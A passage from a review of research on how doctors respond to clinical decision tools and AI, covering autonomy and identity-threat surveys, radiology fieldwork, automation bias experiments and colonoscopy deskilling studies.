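The researchers checked 52 features that might explain the differences, and two predicted greater use. Doctors used a tool more when its developers had checked beforehand that the patient data it needed were available and of good quality, and when they had dealt with other obstacles to the change they wanted, such as the cost of a drug. Consulting local users was also tested and did not predict greater use. This is only weak evidence against the idea that doctors reject what others impose on them, because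 with 52 features and 60 groups of patients, the analysis could easily have missed a real effect.

The evidence that doctors resisted decision tools day to day because of bad design, extra work and poor fit is stronger than the evidence that they did so to protect their autonomy. Concerns about autonomy matter most before a tool arrives and when someone might use its output against the doctor.

### What is new about AI

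Most of this evidence concerns tools that follow written rules. *When is AI "just another innovation"?* (Nilsen, Hald and Neher, 2026) examines whether the lessons carry over to AI by comparing it with evidence-based practices such as guidelines and standard bundles of care for sepsis. The comparison is conceptual and draws on existing literature, not new data.

AI decision support appears to be less novel than its promoters and critics tend to assume. Clinical guidelines also limit doctors' discretion and shift tasks between professions, and hospitals already depended on the companies that sold them electronic records. An AI tool whose workings stay fixed after installation, such as one that looks for nodules on lung scans, can resemble other hospital software.

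The differences are greatest for systems that change after installation and for those that generate text. Four of them bear on resistance.

A doctor who disagrees with a guideline can look up the trials behind it. With many AI systems, nobody can explain a particular recommendation in clinical terms, even if the system does well on average. The Italian surgeon who asked who controls the controller wanted to know who had put the evidence in. Naming those people would not tell a doctor much about a system that learned from millions of records.

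A tool can also become less reliable within months, even if nobody changes it, because the hospital starts treating older patients or changes how it codes diagnoses. Doctors learned from experience when to trust earlier tools, but what they learn about these systems can become outdated. Nilsen and colleagues therefore want hospitals to keep testing a tool for as long as they use it, and to remove it if it is no longer worth the risk.

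A hospital that rents an AI system may have nobody on staff who can change it, and the seller may control the updates, the training data and even the instruments for monitoring performance. By contrast, a hospital in Berg's account could adapt a tool to its own needs, and Cedars-Sinai owned its software outright.

Finally, an AI system can immediately offer what looks like a rival judgement about the patient. Nilsen and colleagues expect this to strain doctors' professional identity more than guidelines did, though they do not think the strain is unique to AI. They also warn that clinicians may accept the output too readily. Researchers mostly worried that doctors would ignore the older tools, but a hospital using AI also has a problem if its doctors never object. After an update or a change in the hospital's patients, those doctors may be the first people able to notice that the advice has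 got worse.

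## Do doctors feel that AI threatens their autonomy?

Few doctors say yes when asked directly. In *Medical clinical minds meet artificial intelligence*, a national survey of Italian physicians, 56.4% disagreed that AI threatened their professional role and 31.5% were neutral, leaving about 12% who agreed. But doctors express more worry in longer conversations, and those who are relaxed about AI in general often object strongly to particular uses of it. Most of the doctors in this research had never used the kind of tool they were discussing.

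### What doctors say in interviews

When Grosser and colleagues searched for qualitative research on AI and physician autonomy in November 2023, they found 369 records and kept seven studies. Only one was explicitly about autonomy, and researchers asked about autonomy by name in only two. In several of the others, doctors raised it when asked about something else. The review is therefore useful for identifying doctors' worries but unreliable for judging how common they are.

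Doctors expected AI to bring both gains and losses in most components of autonomy. In three studies, some feared that AI would make doctors redundant, though in two of those studies other participants thought this impossible. Doctors in six studies raised the risk of legal trouble. A doctor might be liable for disagreeing with a tool that turned out to be right, and a hospital might use AI to search old records for the doctor's mistakes. Some feared that patients would lose faith in a doctor who depended on software, while others thought patients would like the extra evidence.

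*Investigating the Potential Effects of Medical AI Systems on Physician Autonomy* reports interviews with seven German hospital doctors who had used the KINBIOTICS antibiotic tool. Grosser and colleagues asked them about earnings because none of the seven studies had covered the subject. Most expected no meaningful effect on their income, and most expected no loss of clinical autonomy. All seven interviewees wanted doctors to keep making the decisions, some because doctors are legally responsible for them.

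The doctors worried about less direct threats to their autonomy. Some thought that if AI saved money, hospitals would press doctors to follow it, and one imagined that insurers "would likely advocate for listening to AI". Some feared that colleagues would stop reasoning for themselves. One doctor said that being contradicted by the tool would cause uncertainty, but another said it would change nothing, because no AI system could match a doctor's experience and values.

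This is little evidence on which to base a conclusion. The interviews lasted 14 to 34 minutes, and their main purpose was to test the questions. The interviewers' team had also worked on the KINBIOTICS project, so the doctors may have held back criticism of it.

Samhammer, Roller and colleagues (2022) heard a similar account when they interviewed 14 kidney specialists in Berlin for *Nothing works without the doctor*. The doctors had tried an experimental program that predicts whether a transplanted kidney will fail or be rejected within 90 days. The program predicted better than they did, and their own predictions did not improve when they saw its output. Even so, they described it as a safety net or a second opinion, and one called it a nice "on-top thing" that should not become the base of a decision. They worried mainly that younger colleagues would rely on such a tool before developing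 their own instincts, and that doctors would have to explain its results to patients.

Doctors in the Netherlands were more pessimistic. For *The Perceived Influence of AI on the Craftsmanship of Physicians*, Lamberts, Brinkman and colleagues (2026) interviewed 20 hospital physicians about what good medical work meant to them and how AI might change it. The researchers sorted the answers into 12 aspects of the craft. The doctors expected both good and bad effects on six of them, including knowledge and collaboration. They expected mostly good effects on reflection on their own work and involvement with patients, largely because AI might take over paperwork.

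They expected mainly harm to only three aspects, and two of these were forms of autonomy. One was the room that doctors have to make their own decisions. The other was the individual doctor's capacity to use that room, by judging independently and taking responsibility. (The third was ethical orientation, where doctors worried about who would be accountable.)

The Dutch doctors did not object to AI in standard cases, but they feared that hospitals would come to treat its output as the norm and that doctors would have to justify departing from it. A radiologist said that a human can argue for deviating from a protocol, whereas an algorithm "has no idea when it should or shouldn't do that". Doctors made much the same complaint about guidelines in the 1990s. The software narrows a doctor's choices only if colleagues, managers or courts hold the doctor to its output.

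Few of the 20 doctors used AI in routine care, although many had tried chatbots for searching or writing. Lamberts and colleagues also let each doctor decide what counted as AI, so one may have been thinking of a chatbot and another of a program that predicts which patients will miss their appointments.

### Why doctors want the final say

Almost every study reports that doctors want to make the final decision, but their reasons differ. *Many roads lead to Rome* (Van Cauwenberge, Van Biesen and colleagues, 2022) explored these reasons with 24 doctors at Ghent University Hospital, which was about to install electronic records with built-in decision support. The doctors thought aloud while sorting 30 descriptions of what an imaginary tool might do in four clinical situations.

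Some doctors simply wanted control. "I always want to do what I want," said one, who did not want the computer department to be able to block an order. Others needed to understand a recommendation before accepting it, and would follow one that was well explained. A third group appealed to their professional autonomy and said the final choice should always stay with the physician.

Van Cauwenberge and colleagues treat the appeal to professional autonomy as an objective reason and the wish for control as a psychological one. The distinction is weak, because the doctor they quote on professional autonomy states a rule without giving a reason for it. In practice, it matters more whether doctors want control or want to understand, since better explanations could satisfy those who want to understand but not those who want control.

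One doctor gave a better argument, that the AI shows only one road to Rome but "both me and my patient benefit from the road that I know best". A surgeon who has done an operation one way hundreds of times may well get better results with it than with a technique that does slightly better on average in trials. Funer and Wiesing, who hold that doctors have autonomy for the patient's sake, could accept this argument, and a hospital could check it against the surgeon's results.

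The same doctor liked the idea of a tool that would block other people's orders if those people were "cowboys". The doctor who always wanted to do what they wanted also thought that a system with all the necessary information would often be more reliable than a human. Evidence that a tool is accurate will not persuade a doctor who already believes it is accurate but still wants to make the decision.

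### Measuring the threat

Interviews with a few dozen doctors cannot show how strong such feelings are or whether they lead doctors to refuse a tool. To study these questions, researchers measure professional identity threat, the feeling that a tool undermines one's professional competence, standing or role. This includes loss of autonomy but is broader.

The most influential questionnaire comes from Jussupow, Spohrer and Heinzl (2022), in *Identity Threats as a Reason for Resistance to Artificial Intelligence*. Between 2017 and 2019 they surveyed 164 medical students and 42 physicians. Everyone read about Sherlock, an imaginary assistant that resembled IBM's Watson. It ranked treatment options, supplied up to 40 pages of explanation, and agreed with the decisions of renowned cancer boards 90% of the time. The participants then said how far they shared a series of fears, on a scale from 1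 to 5:

| Type of threat | Part | What the participants might fear |
|---|---|---|
| To professional recognition | Expertise | Doctors lose their expert status, or the system replaces some specialties |
| | Status | Doctors sink in the hospital hierarchy or in the eyes of colleagues |
| To professional capabilities | Autonomy | Doctors have less autonomy in their job, and people who are not doctors monitor their decisions more |
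| | Influence | Doctors have less control over decisions, tests and scarce resources |
| | Care | Doctors have less influence on care and treat patients less well |

Jussupow and colleagues also measured resistance, using statements such as not wanting Sherlock to change how one makes clinical decisions. Each extra point of perceived threat to capabilities was associated with 0.40 more points of resistance. Perceived threat to recognition was barely related to resistance after accounting for threat to capabilities, though it was closely related to feeling less competent or less worthy as a person. This evidence suggests that doctors oppose AI because they fear losing control over care, while fear of losing prestige affects how they see themselves more than whether they oppose AI.

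The result is weakened by overlap between the two sets of statements, since someone who fears having less control over clinical decisions will almost automatically not want Sherlock to change how they make them. Also, every statement about professional threat begins with "I fear", so a doctor who expects to lose control over ordering tests, and would be delighted to, has to disagree. The questionnaire therefore measures how much people dread losing autonomy, and could miss a large loss that doctors don't mind.

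*Identity Threat as a Barrier to NHS Psychology Professionals' Adoption* (Pye, Hazell and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 201 psychology professionals in the British health service. It used many of the same statements as Jussupow and colleagues' study but also asked whether people thought the tool would be useful, which the earlier study did not. People who felt that generative AI threatened their professional capabilities were less willing to use it, with a standardised effect of −0.20. Perceived usefulness had an effect of 0.67 to 0.69, more than three times as large. Psychologists are not physicians, but a chatbot comes closer to a therapist's core skill than to a surgeon's, so one might expect identity to matter more to them than to most doctors. The result fits older research on decision tools, in which poor design and extra work put clinicians off more often than the fear of losing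 autonomy did.

### What makes the feeling stronger

An experiment can show what causes a sense of threat, which surveys of this kind cannot. In *Perceived Trust and Professional Identity Threat in AI-Based Clinical Decision Support Systems*, Ackerhans, Wehkamp and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned each of 292 people to one of eight versions of an imaginary tool that warned of sepsis within the next 48 hours. The versions differed in whether they explained the risk score, whether they gave detailed treatment advice or only a general call for prevention, and whether they required the user to sign.

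Having to sign increased the sense of threat by 0.34 points on a five-point scale in the full model, though the reported simple correlation implies a difference of only about 0.17 points between participants who had to sign and those who did not. This increase is consistent with the worries about liability in the interviews. Detailed treatment advice had no detectable effect on threat, and it raised trust by 0.26 points.

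Explanations clearly raised trust, by 0.51 points, but their effect on the sense of threat is less clear. Ackerhans and colleagues report that explanations increased threat directly and reduced it slightly by raising trust. In a separate test, however, overall threat did not differ significantly between people who saw an explanation and people who did not. That result is probably more useful to a hospital choosing a tool.

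All these effects are small, even compared with the low average threat score of 1.9 out of 5, which is close to "disagree". Of the 292 participants, 278 were medical students and only eight were physicians. Few of them have probably had to defend a signed treatment decision to a lawyer or a head of department, so the experiment may understate how much a signature matters to doctors.

Students may also exaggerate the threat. Moldt, Festl-Wietek and colleagues (2026), in *AI Perceptions, Professional Identity, and AI-Supported Clinical Decisions*, surveyed 93 German medical students and 65 clinicians. The students felt more threatened by 0.69 standard deviations, which means the average student felt more threatened than about three-quarters of clinicians. Yet the two groups expected nearly identical practical benefits from AI, and people who expected more benefits did not feel significantly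 less threatened. If that is right, hospitals will not calm anxious doctors by telling them how useful the tool is.

Moldt and colleagues, however, used a different scale. Its six statements cover topics such as confidence in one's skills, patients' trust and professional reputation. Respondents agreed most with the statement that doctors will have to keep updating their skills, which many people would not call a threat. None of the six is about who makes the decision. Two studies can therefore both report "identity threat" even though they measured rather different things.

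In a second part of the study, the researchers used birthdays to assign 68 other clinicians one of three cases to read. In the first, an AI system departed from the guidelines in intensive care. In the second, it disagreed with an emergency team under time pressure, and in the third, it joined a cancer patient and a doctor in choosing a treatment. Clinicians scored explainability lower in the emergency case (3.92 out of 5) than in intensive care (4.47) or cancer care (4.54), and the type of case accounted for 14% of the variation. Perhaps doctors in a hurry care less about explanations. Across all three cases, though, clinicians mostly rejected relying on the AI without understanding it, even under time pressure. The groups were too small to reveal any but large differences, and responses to the statements within each scale did not correlate well with one another.

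### How doctors judge colleagues who use AI

Other doctors can also restrict a doctor's freedom to use AI. In August and September 2024, Yang, Dai and colleagues (2025), in *Peer perceptions of clinicians using generative AI in medical decision-making*, ran an experiment with 276 clinicians at Johns Hopkins hospitals in Baltimore, of whom 178 were physicians. Each read about a doctor choosing a new drug for a patient with diabetes. In one version the doctor used no generative AI, in another the doctor relied on it as the main basis for the decision, and in a third the doctor used it only to verify the decision. The clinicians then rated the doctor:

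| | No generative AI | AI to verify | AI as main basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinical skill (out of 7) | 5.93 | 4.99 | 3.79 |
| Overall competence (out of 7) | 5.99 | 4.94 | 3.71 |
| Patient's experience of care (out of 5) | 4.48 | 3.72 | 3.08 |

Clinicians' ratings of a doctor's skill fell by about one and a half standard deviations when the doctor relied on AI, which is a very large effect for an experiment of this kind. The ratings fell by almost a full point even when the doctor used AI only to check a decision. Yet the same clinicians rated generative AI as somewhat useful for making accurate assessments (4.30 out of 7), and a version customised by their own institution as more useful (4.96).

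Some of this may be sensible, since a clinician who had seen the chatbots of 2024 make mistakes might doubt a colleague who let one choose a drug. That explains the low rating for relying on AI better than it explains why doctors who only checked their decisions with AI were rated below those who didn't use it, since checking a decision should not make it worse. The participants were volunteers from a mailing list of about 4,000 people at one health system, and clinicians with strong views may have been more likely to answer.

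The public seems to react the same way. The Rural Health Information Center's *Doctors Who Use AI Perceived Less Favorably, Survey Suggests* (2025) describes an experiment in which 1,276 American adults saw invented advertisements for family doctors and rated those who used AI as less competent, trustworthy and empathetic.

The Johns Hopkins result changes how to read the interviews. If doctors look down on colleagues who let AI decide, a doctor has a good reason to tell an interviewer that AI is only a tool and that the final decision is always the doctor's. Most probably mean it, but saying so also protects their reputation. Colleagues' disapproval also limits clinical autonomy, because it discourages doctors from using a tool that they may think would help the patient. This limit comes from the profession, not from a hospital or an insurer.

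### What the large surveys ask

The AMA's *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* collected responses from 1,692 American physicians in January and February 2026. The AMA announced that 81% use AI in their practices, but that figure includes the 9% of respondents who were uncertain which AI applications their practice offered. The share who said they had brought at least one application into their practice was 72%, up from 48% in 2024.

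Most of that use has little to do with clinical decisions. About 39% used AI to summarise research and standards of care, and 28% to write up visits or billing codes. Only 17% used it to help with diagnosis, up from 12% in 2024. So many of the doctors who tell the AMA that they like AI are thinking of note-taking software, which ranks at the very bottom of Liu and Liu's scale, if it belongs on the scale at all.

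Doctors were fairly positive overall. About three-quarters thought AI gave them an advantage in caring for patients, and 40% were as concerned as they were excited. The AMA asked whether AI would help or harm ten things, including efficiency, revenue, burnout and privacy, but doctors' control over decisions was not one of them. The closest questions were about skills and influence. 70% worried that medical students and residents would lose their skills, while only 28% worried about losing their own. The doctors in Ghent also thought the risk was mostly to other people.

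Of the doctors surveyed, 55% wanted a consulting role in decisions about AI in their practice, and another 30% wanted responsibility for those decisions. Most doctors in a separate survey covered by Fierce Healthcare felt they had little or no such influence, so many doctors probably want a say and do not have one. Doctors can want control over how AI is introduced without feeling threatened by it.

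### Why the answers differ

Doctors who have used a tool seem to worry less about losing decisions to it. The KINBIOTICS and Berlin doctors had used a real one, while the Dutch and Ghent doctors were mostly imagining one. In the review by Grosser and colleagues, the only study of experienced users, among 12 Italian radiologists, was one of two that reported no worry about AI encroaching on clinical decisions. The radiologists saw AI as one of many things that inform a decision. Liberati and colleagues found much the same with older tools, where fears of humiliation came from the hospital that had no such tool.

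This is suggestive at best, because the studies differ in many other ways. Real tools are usually narrow, and a doctor who has used a program that suggests antibiotics knows how little else it can do, whereas Jussupow and colleagues deliberately described a powerful system. Doctors who agree to test a tool probably liked the idea to begin with. Doctors may also adapt to a tool. One who has drifted into following it without noticing would honestly report no loss of autonomy, and neither interviews nor questionnaires can rule this out.

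Doctors' sense of autonomy probably depends more on whether they are free to ignore the tool than on whether they have tried it. In one reviewed study, doctors in Singapore and India thought AI would not harm their autonomy as long as they could choose whether to adopt it, and they worried more about relying on it too much if its use became mandatory. Many of the other fears also involve compulsion, such as hospitals treating the output as the norm, insurers wanting it followed, or a signature tying the doctor to it. Participants in the survey *Artificial Intelligence in Prehospital Tele-Emergency Medicine* said that, even without a rule, doctors avoid disagreeing with AI because they fear the legal consequences of an error.

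None of these studies compared a voluntary tool with the same tool after it became compulsory, so the most important question, whether making a tool compulsory changes how doctors feel about it, remains open. The reassuring answers come largely from people who could still decline to use the tool.

Less experienced people feel more threatened. In Jussupow and colleagues' survey, students scored about half a standard deviation higher than physicians on perceived threat to their capabilities, and Moldt and colleagues found a similar gap on their own scale. In the AMA survey, 35% of doctors in their first ten years of practice were worried about losing their own skills, compared with 21% of those with more than 30 years of practice. This contrasts with the older research, in which junior doctors liked decision tools better than senior ones did.

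Both findings can be true. A junior doctor on a night shift may be grateful for a recommendation and still wonder what the job will look like in twenty years, while a consultant near retirement needs less help and has less reason to worry about the future. Experience may not be the whole explanation, though, because the students also knew less about AI than the physicians did, and more of them were women.

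The evidence on differences between specialties is poor. In the AMA survey, primary care doctors worried more about losing their skills (34%) than surgeons did (24%). That makes sense if AI can take over more of the reasoning in a general consultation than of the manual work in an operation. Radiologists have the longest experience of AI, and in the interviews they were split. Some feared becoming mere assistants to the software, while others thought their complex cases and contact with patients would protect them. Jussupow and colleagues compared specialties, but their sample had only three general practitioners, five surgeons and hardly any radiologists or pathologists, so the averages mean very little.

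## How do doctors use AI advice, and does using it weaken their skill?

Doctors almost always tell interviewers that they make the final decision, and researchers who have watched them work with AI agree. But they can do so after weighing the software's advice or without considering it. Lebovitz, Lifshitz-Assaf and Levina (2022), in *To Engage or Not to Engage with AI for Critical Judgments*, found both habits in one hospital.

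### Three departments in one hospital

For ten months from January 2019, the researchers followed 40 radiologists at a large teaching hospital in an American city. They observed for more than 500 hours, took notes on over 1,000 cases and held 33 interviews, 21 of them informally during work or short breaks.

The hospital had a different AI tool in each of three departments. In chest imaging, the tool circled possible nodules on lung CT scans. Nodules are small lumps, a few of which are cancer. In breast imaging, the tool marked suspicious spots on mammograms. In children's imaging, it estimated a child's "bone age" from a hand X-ray, which helps doctors decide whether to prescribe growth hormone. Each tool had performed about as well as radiologists in published tests, but none gave reasons for its results.

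The radiologists formed an opinion from the image before opening the tool's result. In all three departments, the result usually differed from their opinion. This made them less certain, because they could not ask the software to explain a disagreement as they could a colleague.

The chest radiologists investigated the marked areas by zooming in, scrolling through neighbouring slices of the scan, changing the contrast and looking at older scans. When the tool marked three spots that one radiologist had not flagged, he rejected one and added the other two to his report. Another radiologist, when the results failed to load, messaged a technician, then phoned, and put the case aside while she waited. The radiologists regularly changed their first opinion, and they felt surer of the final one even when they overruled the tool.

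The breast radiologists mostly glanced at the marks and dismissed them. Each radiologist saw images from over 100 patients a day and spent less than three minutes on each patient. Years of marks on harmless scars and calcium deposits had convinced them that the tool wasted their time, and one called it "just another step for me to do". The absence of a mark did not help them either, because they would not cancel the biopsy of a worrying spot just because the software had not marked it.

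The children's radiologists had been enthusiastic about their tool, but they, too, rarely changed their minds. They normally compared the X-ray with a textbook of standard images one year apart, whereas the tool gave answers such as 11 years and 8 months, and nobody could see how it had arrived at the months. A puzzled radiologist could only look at the same X-ray and textbook again.

Lebovitz and colleagues suggest that the difference came from the work itself. The chest radiologists were often unsure whether a white dot was a nodule, and they could check it on a detailed scan. The breast radiologists were at least as unsure but had no time to check. The children's radiologists were already fairly confident and had only one flat image to consult. Attitudes to AI do not explain the difference, since all three departments viewed new technology favorably, and senior and junior radiologists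 used the tools in similar ways. In research on older decision tools, too, time and fit with the work mattered more day to day than hurt pride.

Lebovitz and colleagues write that doctors in the breast and children's departments mostly either ignored the AI's results or accepted them blindly, which they call close to automation. That description seems to fit a doctor who accepts every result without thinking. But in nearly all the cases they describe, doctors ignored the results, and a radiologist who ignores the tool works much as radiologists did before it arrived, only a little more slowly.

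The researchers had no long-term records of what happened to patients, so they could not tell whether the chest radiologists made better diagnoses, either. In one breast case, a radiologist had called a woman back because of an area the tool had not marked, and a colleague who saw the new images judged the area harmless. Following the tool might have spared her the visit, but only her later health could show whether the colleague was right.

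These 2019 tools could do little more than mark a place or print a number. The developers of the bone-age software could already produce maps of which parts of the X-ray had mattered most, but the hospital had not installed that feature. Language-model assistants can now give reasons in ordinary words and answer follow-up questions, which would remove one obstacle, but a breast radiologist would still have no more than three minutes.

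### Overruling the software, and being swayed by it

Doctors sometimes overrule AI because they have information about the patient that it lacks. For *Invisible to Machines* (2024), Anichini, Natali and Cabitza observed resident doctors as they started using a chest X-ray tool in 2019 and 2020. The tool labelled one X-ray as tuberculosis because of cavities in the lung. The resident knew that other diseases cause similar cavities, read in the emergency doctor's notes that the patient had pneumonia, and ruled out tuberculosis. The tool labelled another X-ray "normal" although the lungs were unusually large. The resident agreed only after checking whether the patient had breathing trouble or was simply tall and thin.

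Doctors who used a mammography tool from the same company also said it left out factors they considered: the patient's age, family history, older images and how a lump felt to the touch.

Funer and Wiesing would approve of the resident's decision about tuberculosis, because the resident had a reason to think the tool was wrong for that patient. That reason rested on information nobody had given the software. If a hospital connects a newer system to the whole patient record, its doctors will need other reasons to disagree with it. Abbott expected professions to base their authority on what a product cannot do, but the limits of an AI system can change with the next update.

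By 2022, some hospitals were using AI for more than a second opinion. For *Sorting Out Agencies in AI-supported Radiological Work Practices*, Galsgaard and Buch observed and interviewed 14 staff at two Danish hospitals in 2022 and 2023. At one hospital, two radiologists had always read each screening mammogram independently. The hospital had begun letting AI replace the first reader when it rated the risk of cancer as low. Radiologists still did both readings of the other mammograms, and they could look at the AI's marks and risk score.

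The radiologists reacted in different ways. One, with over 30 years of experience, often ignored the AI because it slowed the work down. Another thought it a much safer first reader than a junior colleague. A third, called Theta in the study, noticed that they were more likely to call a woman back for tests when the AI gave a middling score, even if they had found nothing suspicious in the images. Yet Theta found it easy to overrule a low score.

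Theta also found that the readings were no longer independent. The screen showed who had read the images first. A colleague's name meant the AI had rated the risk medium or high, and the AI's name meant it had rated the risk low. Theta therefore knew roughly how the AI had rated the risk before looking at the images, and then tended to check the AI's marks instead of reading the whole picture.

The American breast radiologists treated reassurance from the software much as Theta did. A missed cancer is worse than an unnecessary test for both patient and doctor, so doctors may accept the AI's suspicions and disregard its reassurance. A tool that a hospital buys to save work can therefore lead to more tests, though some of them will be worthwhile. Two Danish radiologists overlooked an area that the AI had flagged, and called the woman back only because they noticed something else in the same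 breast. The radiologist who examined her found a large cancer in the flagged area, and now rechecks the AI's warnings and spends much longer on each image.

At the other Danish hospital, where AI graded knee arthritis, an experienced radiographer (the person who takes the X-rays) disagreed with one of its first readings. A senior radiologist confirmed that the AI was wrong, and the radiographer sent the patient for another scan. The team introducing the AI then agreed to keep the error quiet. Although nobody had forbidden overriding the AI, the radiographer later regretted intervening because it had put the project at risk.

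### When the advice is wrong

Automation bias means following a machine's advice when one's own judgement would have been better. Observers in a hospital can rarely identify it because nobody knows at the time whether the doctor or the machine is right, but experimenters can identify it by deliberately giving doctors wrong advice.

In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to grade 50 mammograms using suggestions they believed came from an AI system. When the suggestion was correct, radiologists at every level of experience chose the right grade about 80% of the time. When it was wrong, the least experienced did so only 20% of the time, those with moderate experience 25%, and the most experienced 45%, so experience gave only partial protection. The early suggestions were all correct, which probably encouraged trust, and a wrong grade does not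 always mean a missed cancer.

Language models can mislead doctors in the same way. Qazi and colleagues (2025), in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning*, gave 44 doctors in Pakistan a chatbot's advice on six written cases. All had taken a course on using AI. Half received advice with deliberate errors in three cases. They scored about 73% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 85% for the others.

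Doctors also ignore good advice. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (2024), Goh and colleagues tested 50 American doctors on difficult cases. Those given access to the chatbot GPT-4 scored 76%, and those with only their usual sources scored 74%. GPT-4 working alone scored 16 points higher than the doctors without it.

Ignoring good advice has probably become a more serious mistake than following bad advice, because the software has improved. *Will AI make doctors better—or make them less skilled?* (Tanner, 2026) describes a Harvard-led study in which the OpenAI model o1-preview matched or surpassed well-trained physicians at emergency triage and at managing cases. OpenAI released that model in 2024, and stronger ones have followed. But better software also makes it harder to avoid automation bias, the tendency to accept a computer's suggestions without enough scrutiny.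 A doctor who sees one error in five hundred suggestions has less reason to check them, and less practice in noticing errors, than a doctor who sees one in five.

### Learning to read the body by drawing it

Doctors need skill of their own to recognise the software's rare errors. A doctor who can no longer read a scan unaided may still be allowed to disagree with the software but can't tell when to do so. Deskilling means losing an ability because one no longer does the task unaided. McKinlay expected employers to strip the skill out of medical work, but doctors may also give it up themselves.

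van Voorst (2025), in *“No longer morally justifiable” temporal dynamics of care*, describes a hospital in Scandinavia where this seems to be starting. Van Voorst, an anthropologist at the University of Amsterdam, was leading a team that interviewed 50 physicians in several countries about working with AI. The Scandinavian radiologists had helped to develop a system that outlines organs and tumours on scans of patients with breast or pelvic cancer, so that doctors can plan their treatment. A person needs about four hours to make such a drawing, and the AI needs about fifteen minutes. One radiologist said that with this speed available it was "simply not morally justifiable to wait for a human doctor". A colleague added that the drawing training for new doctors would have to stop eventually.

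Drawing organs on scans also helps trainees learn to read the body. They look at hundreds of scans and trace the edges of the organs by hand on several dozen. The experienced doctors insisted that trainees needed this practice even more now, because somebody has to catch the AI's mistakes. For example, it drew organs wrongly when patients were obese or lay on their side. Yet the same doctors, sometimes in the same sentence, predicted that the training would disappear.

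The doctors' moral argument is weaker than it sounds. Patients did benefit, since they could now get a diagnosis and a treatment date on the same day, instead of sometimes waiting two days. But the doctors did not see more patients. They spent the time they saved checking the AI's drawings and voluntarily uploading images to improve it. They also admitted that a few hours would probably make little difference to someone whose cancer was already advanced. Their argument is stronger in a hospital with too few doctors, where spending four hours on one drawing makes another patient wait that long.

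Even there, the hospital does not have to choose between the patient and the trainee. The AI could do the drawing for today's patient while the trainee draws on the scan of a patient treated last year and compares the result with the drawing the surgeon or radiotherapist used. This would take staff time but would not keep any patient waiting. The prediction that training will end therefore looks more like a guess about what hospitals will pay for than a conclusion about ethics.

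Van Voorst thinks the doctors' belief that AI will inevitably dominate medicine is helping to make it happen. The profession controls its own training, yet these doctors expected to give up a part of it that they considered essential. Van Voorst mentions no manager or insurer who had asked them to.

### Colonoscopy without the AI

The best-known measurement of deskilling comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor passes a camera through the large bowel to find and remove adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. The usual measure of quality is the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one. Patients of doctors with higher rates are less likely to develop bowel cancer later. AI software marks suspicious spots on the live video, and in a combined analysis of 20 randomised trials it raised the detection rate by 8.1 percentage points.

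Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, examined how well doctors perform colonoscopies without AI after they have started using it. Four Polish centres introduced AI at the end of 2021 as part of a trial in which the date of the examination determined whether it was used. The researchers compared 795 examinations from the three months before AI was introduced with 648 unassisted ones from the three months after. The adenoma detection rate fell from 28.4% to 22.4%, though the true fall could plausibly be anywhere from 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points.

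Each of the 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and they averaged more than 27 years of experience. Most had a lower rate after their centres introduced AI. The Hospitalist reports that the rate fell in all four centres, though by very different amounts, and that Budzyń and Romańczyk do not conclude that doctors should avoid AI.

The study compared two periods, so something else may have changed between autumn and winter. The later patients were slightly younger, and more of them were men. The fall remained after the researchers adjusted for age and sex, but they couldn't adjust for differences they had not recorded. The average number of advanced adenomas, the most dangerous kind, was the same in both periods, which suggests that the doctors were mostly missing less serious growths. But advanced adenomas are rare, so the study could easily have failed to detect a small change.

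"Deskilling" may also be the wrong word for it, since a doctor with 27 years of experience is unlikely to forget how to find an adenoma in three months. Perhaps the doctors had got used to the software directing their attention and looked less carefully without it. Fortune (2025) reports that Romańczyk called the result a surprise and blamed it partly on over-reliance. In an earlier experiment by Troya and colleagues, doctors' eyes travelled over less of the screen when the software was on.

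If the cause is a habit, the effect may wear off. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial that tested this at three Norwegian clinics. Thirteen doctors worked without AI, then with it, then without it again. Seven were inexperienced, having done between 100 and 1,000 colonoscopies. The researchers counted examinations in which the doctor found at least one polyp (a growth on the bowel wall) of 5 millimetres or more. This is quicker to record than adenomas because it doesn't require a laboratory.

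| | Poland, experienced doctors | Norway, inexperienced doctors | Norway, experienced doctors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of doctors | 19 | 7 | 6 |
| What they had to find | An adenoma or cancer | A polyp of at least 5 mm | A polyp of at least 5 mm |
| Rate before AI | 28.4% | 31.9% | 28.3% |
| Rate while using AI | Not part of the main comparison | 39.5% | 26.7% |
| Later rate without AI | 22.4% | 36.3% | 27.2% |
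| When researchers measured the later rate | While doctors still used AI on other days | After the clinics had removed it | After the clinics had removed it |

The inexperienced Norwegian doctors found clearly more polyps with the AI. After the clinics removed it, their combined detection rate was still higher than at the start, but mainly because the three doctors who had begun with the lowest rates did only 14 to 25 colonoscopies each in the last phase, which reduced their weight in the combined rate. When the researchers allowed for differences between doctors, the gain almost disappeared. The mix of patients had also changed, which may have affected the rates. Among the experienced doctors, three got better and three got worse, and the AI made no clear difference at any stage.

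Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the Polish effect is temporary, since the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days. Another plausible explanation is that the experienced Norwegian doctors never relied on the AI, since they found no more polyps with it than without it, so taking it away would not have made them worse. The Norwegian trial is also too small to rule out a modest loss or gain.

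There is little evidence of any kind. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a critical narrative review of AI and clinical reasoning, found direct evidence on skill after exposure to AI only in the Polish study.

### Can the tools teach?

The Norwegian researchers had expected the inexperienced doctors to keep their gains after they stopped using the AI, but the doctors did not. The software helped them find polyps while they used it, but did not noticeably improve their own skill.

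Other evidence is more encouraging. Pedersen and colleagues cite a three-year study by Okumura and colleagues, in which doctors' unassisted detection rates held steady after AI was introduced. Doctors who already found many adenomas improved faster, while weaker ones did not. Three years is long enough for doctors to improve through ordinary practice, though, so the AI may have contributed little to the improvement.

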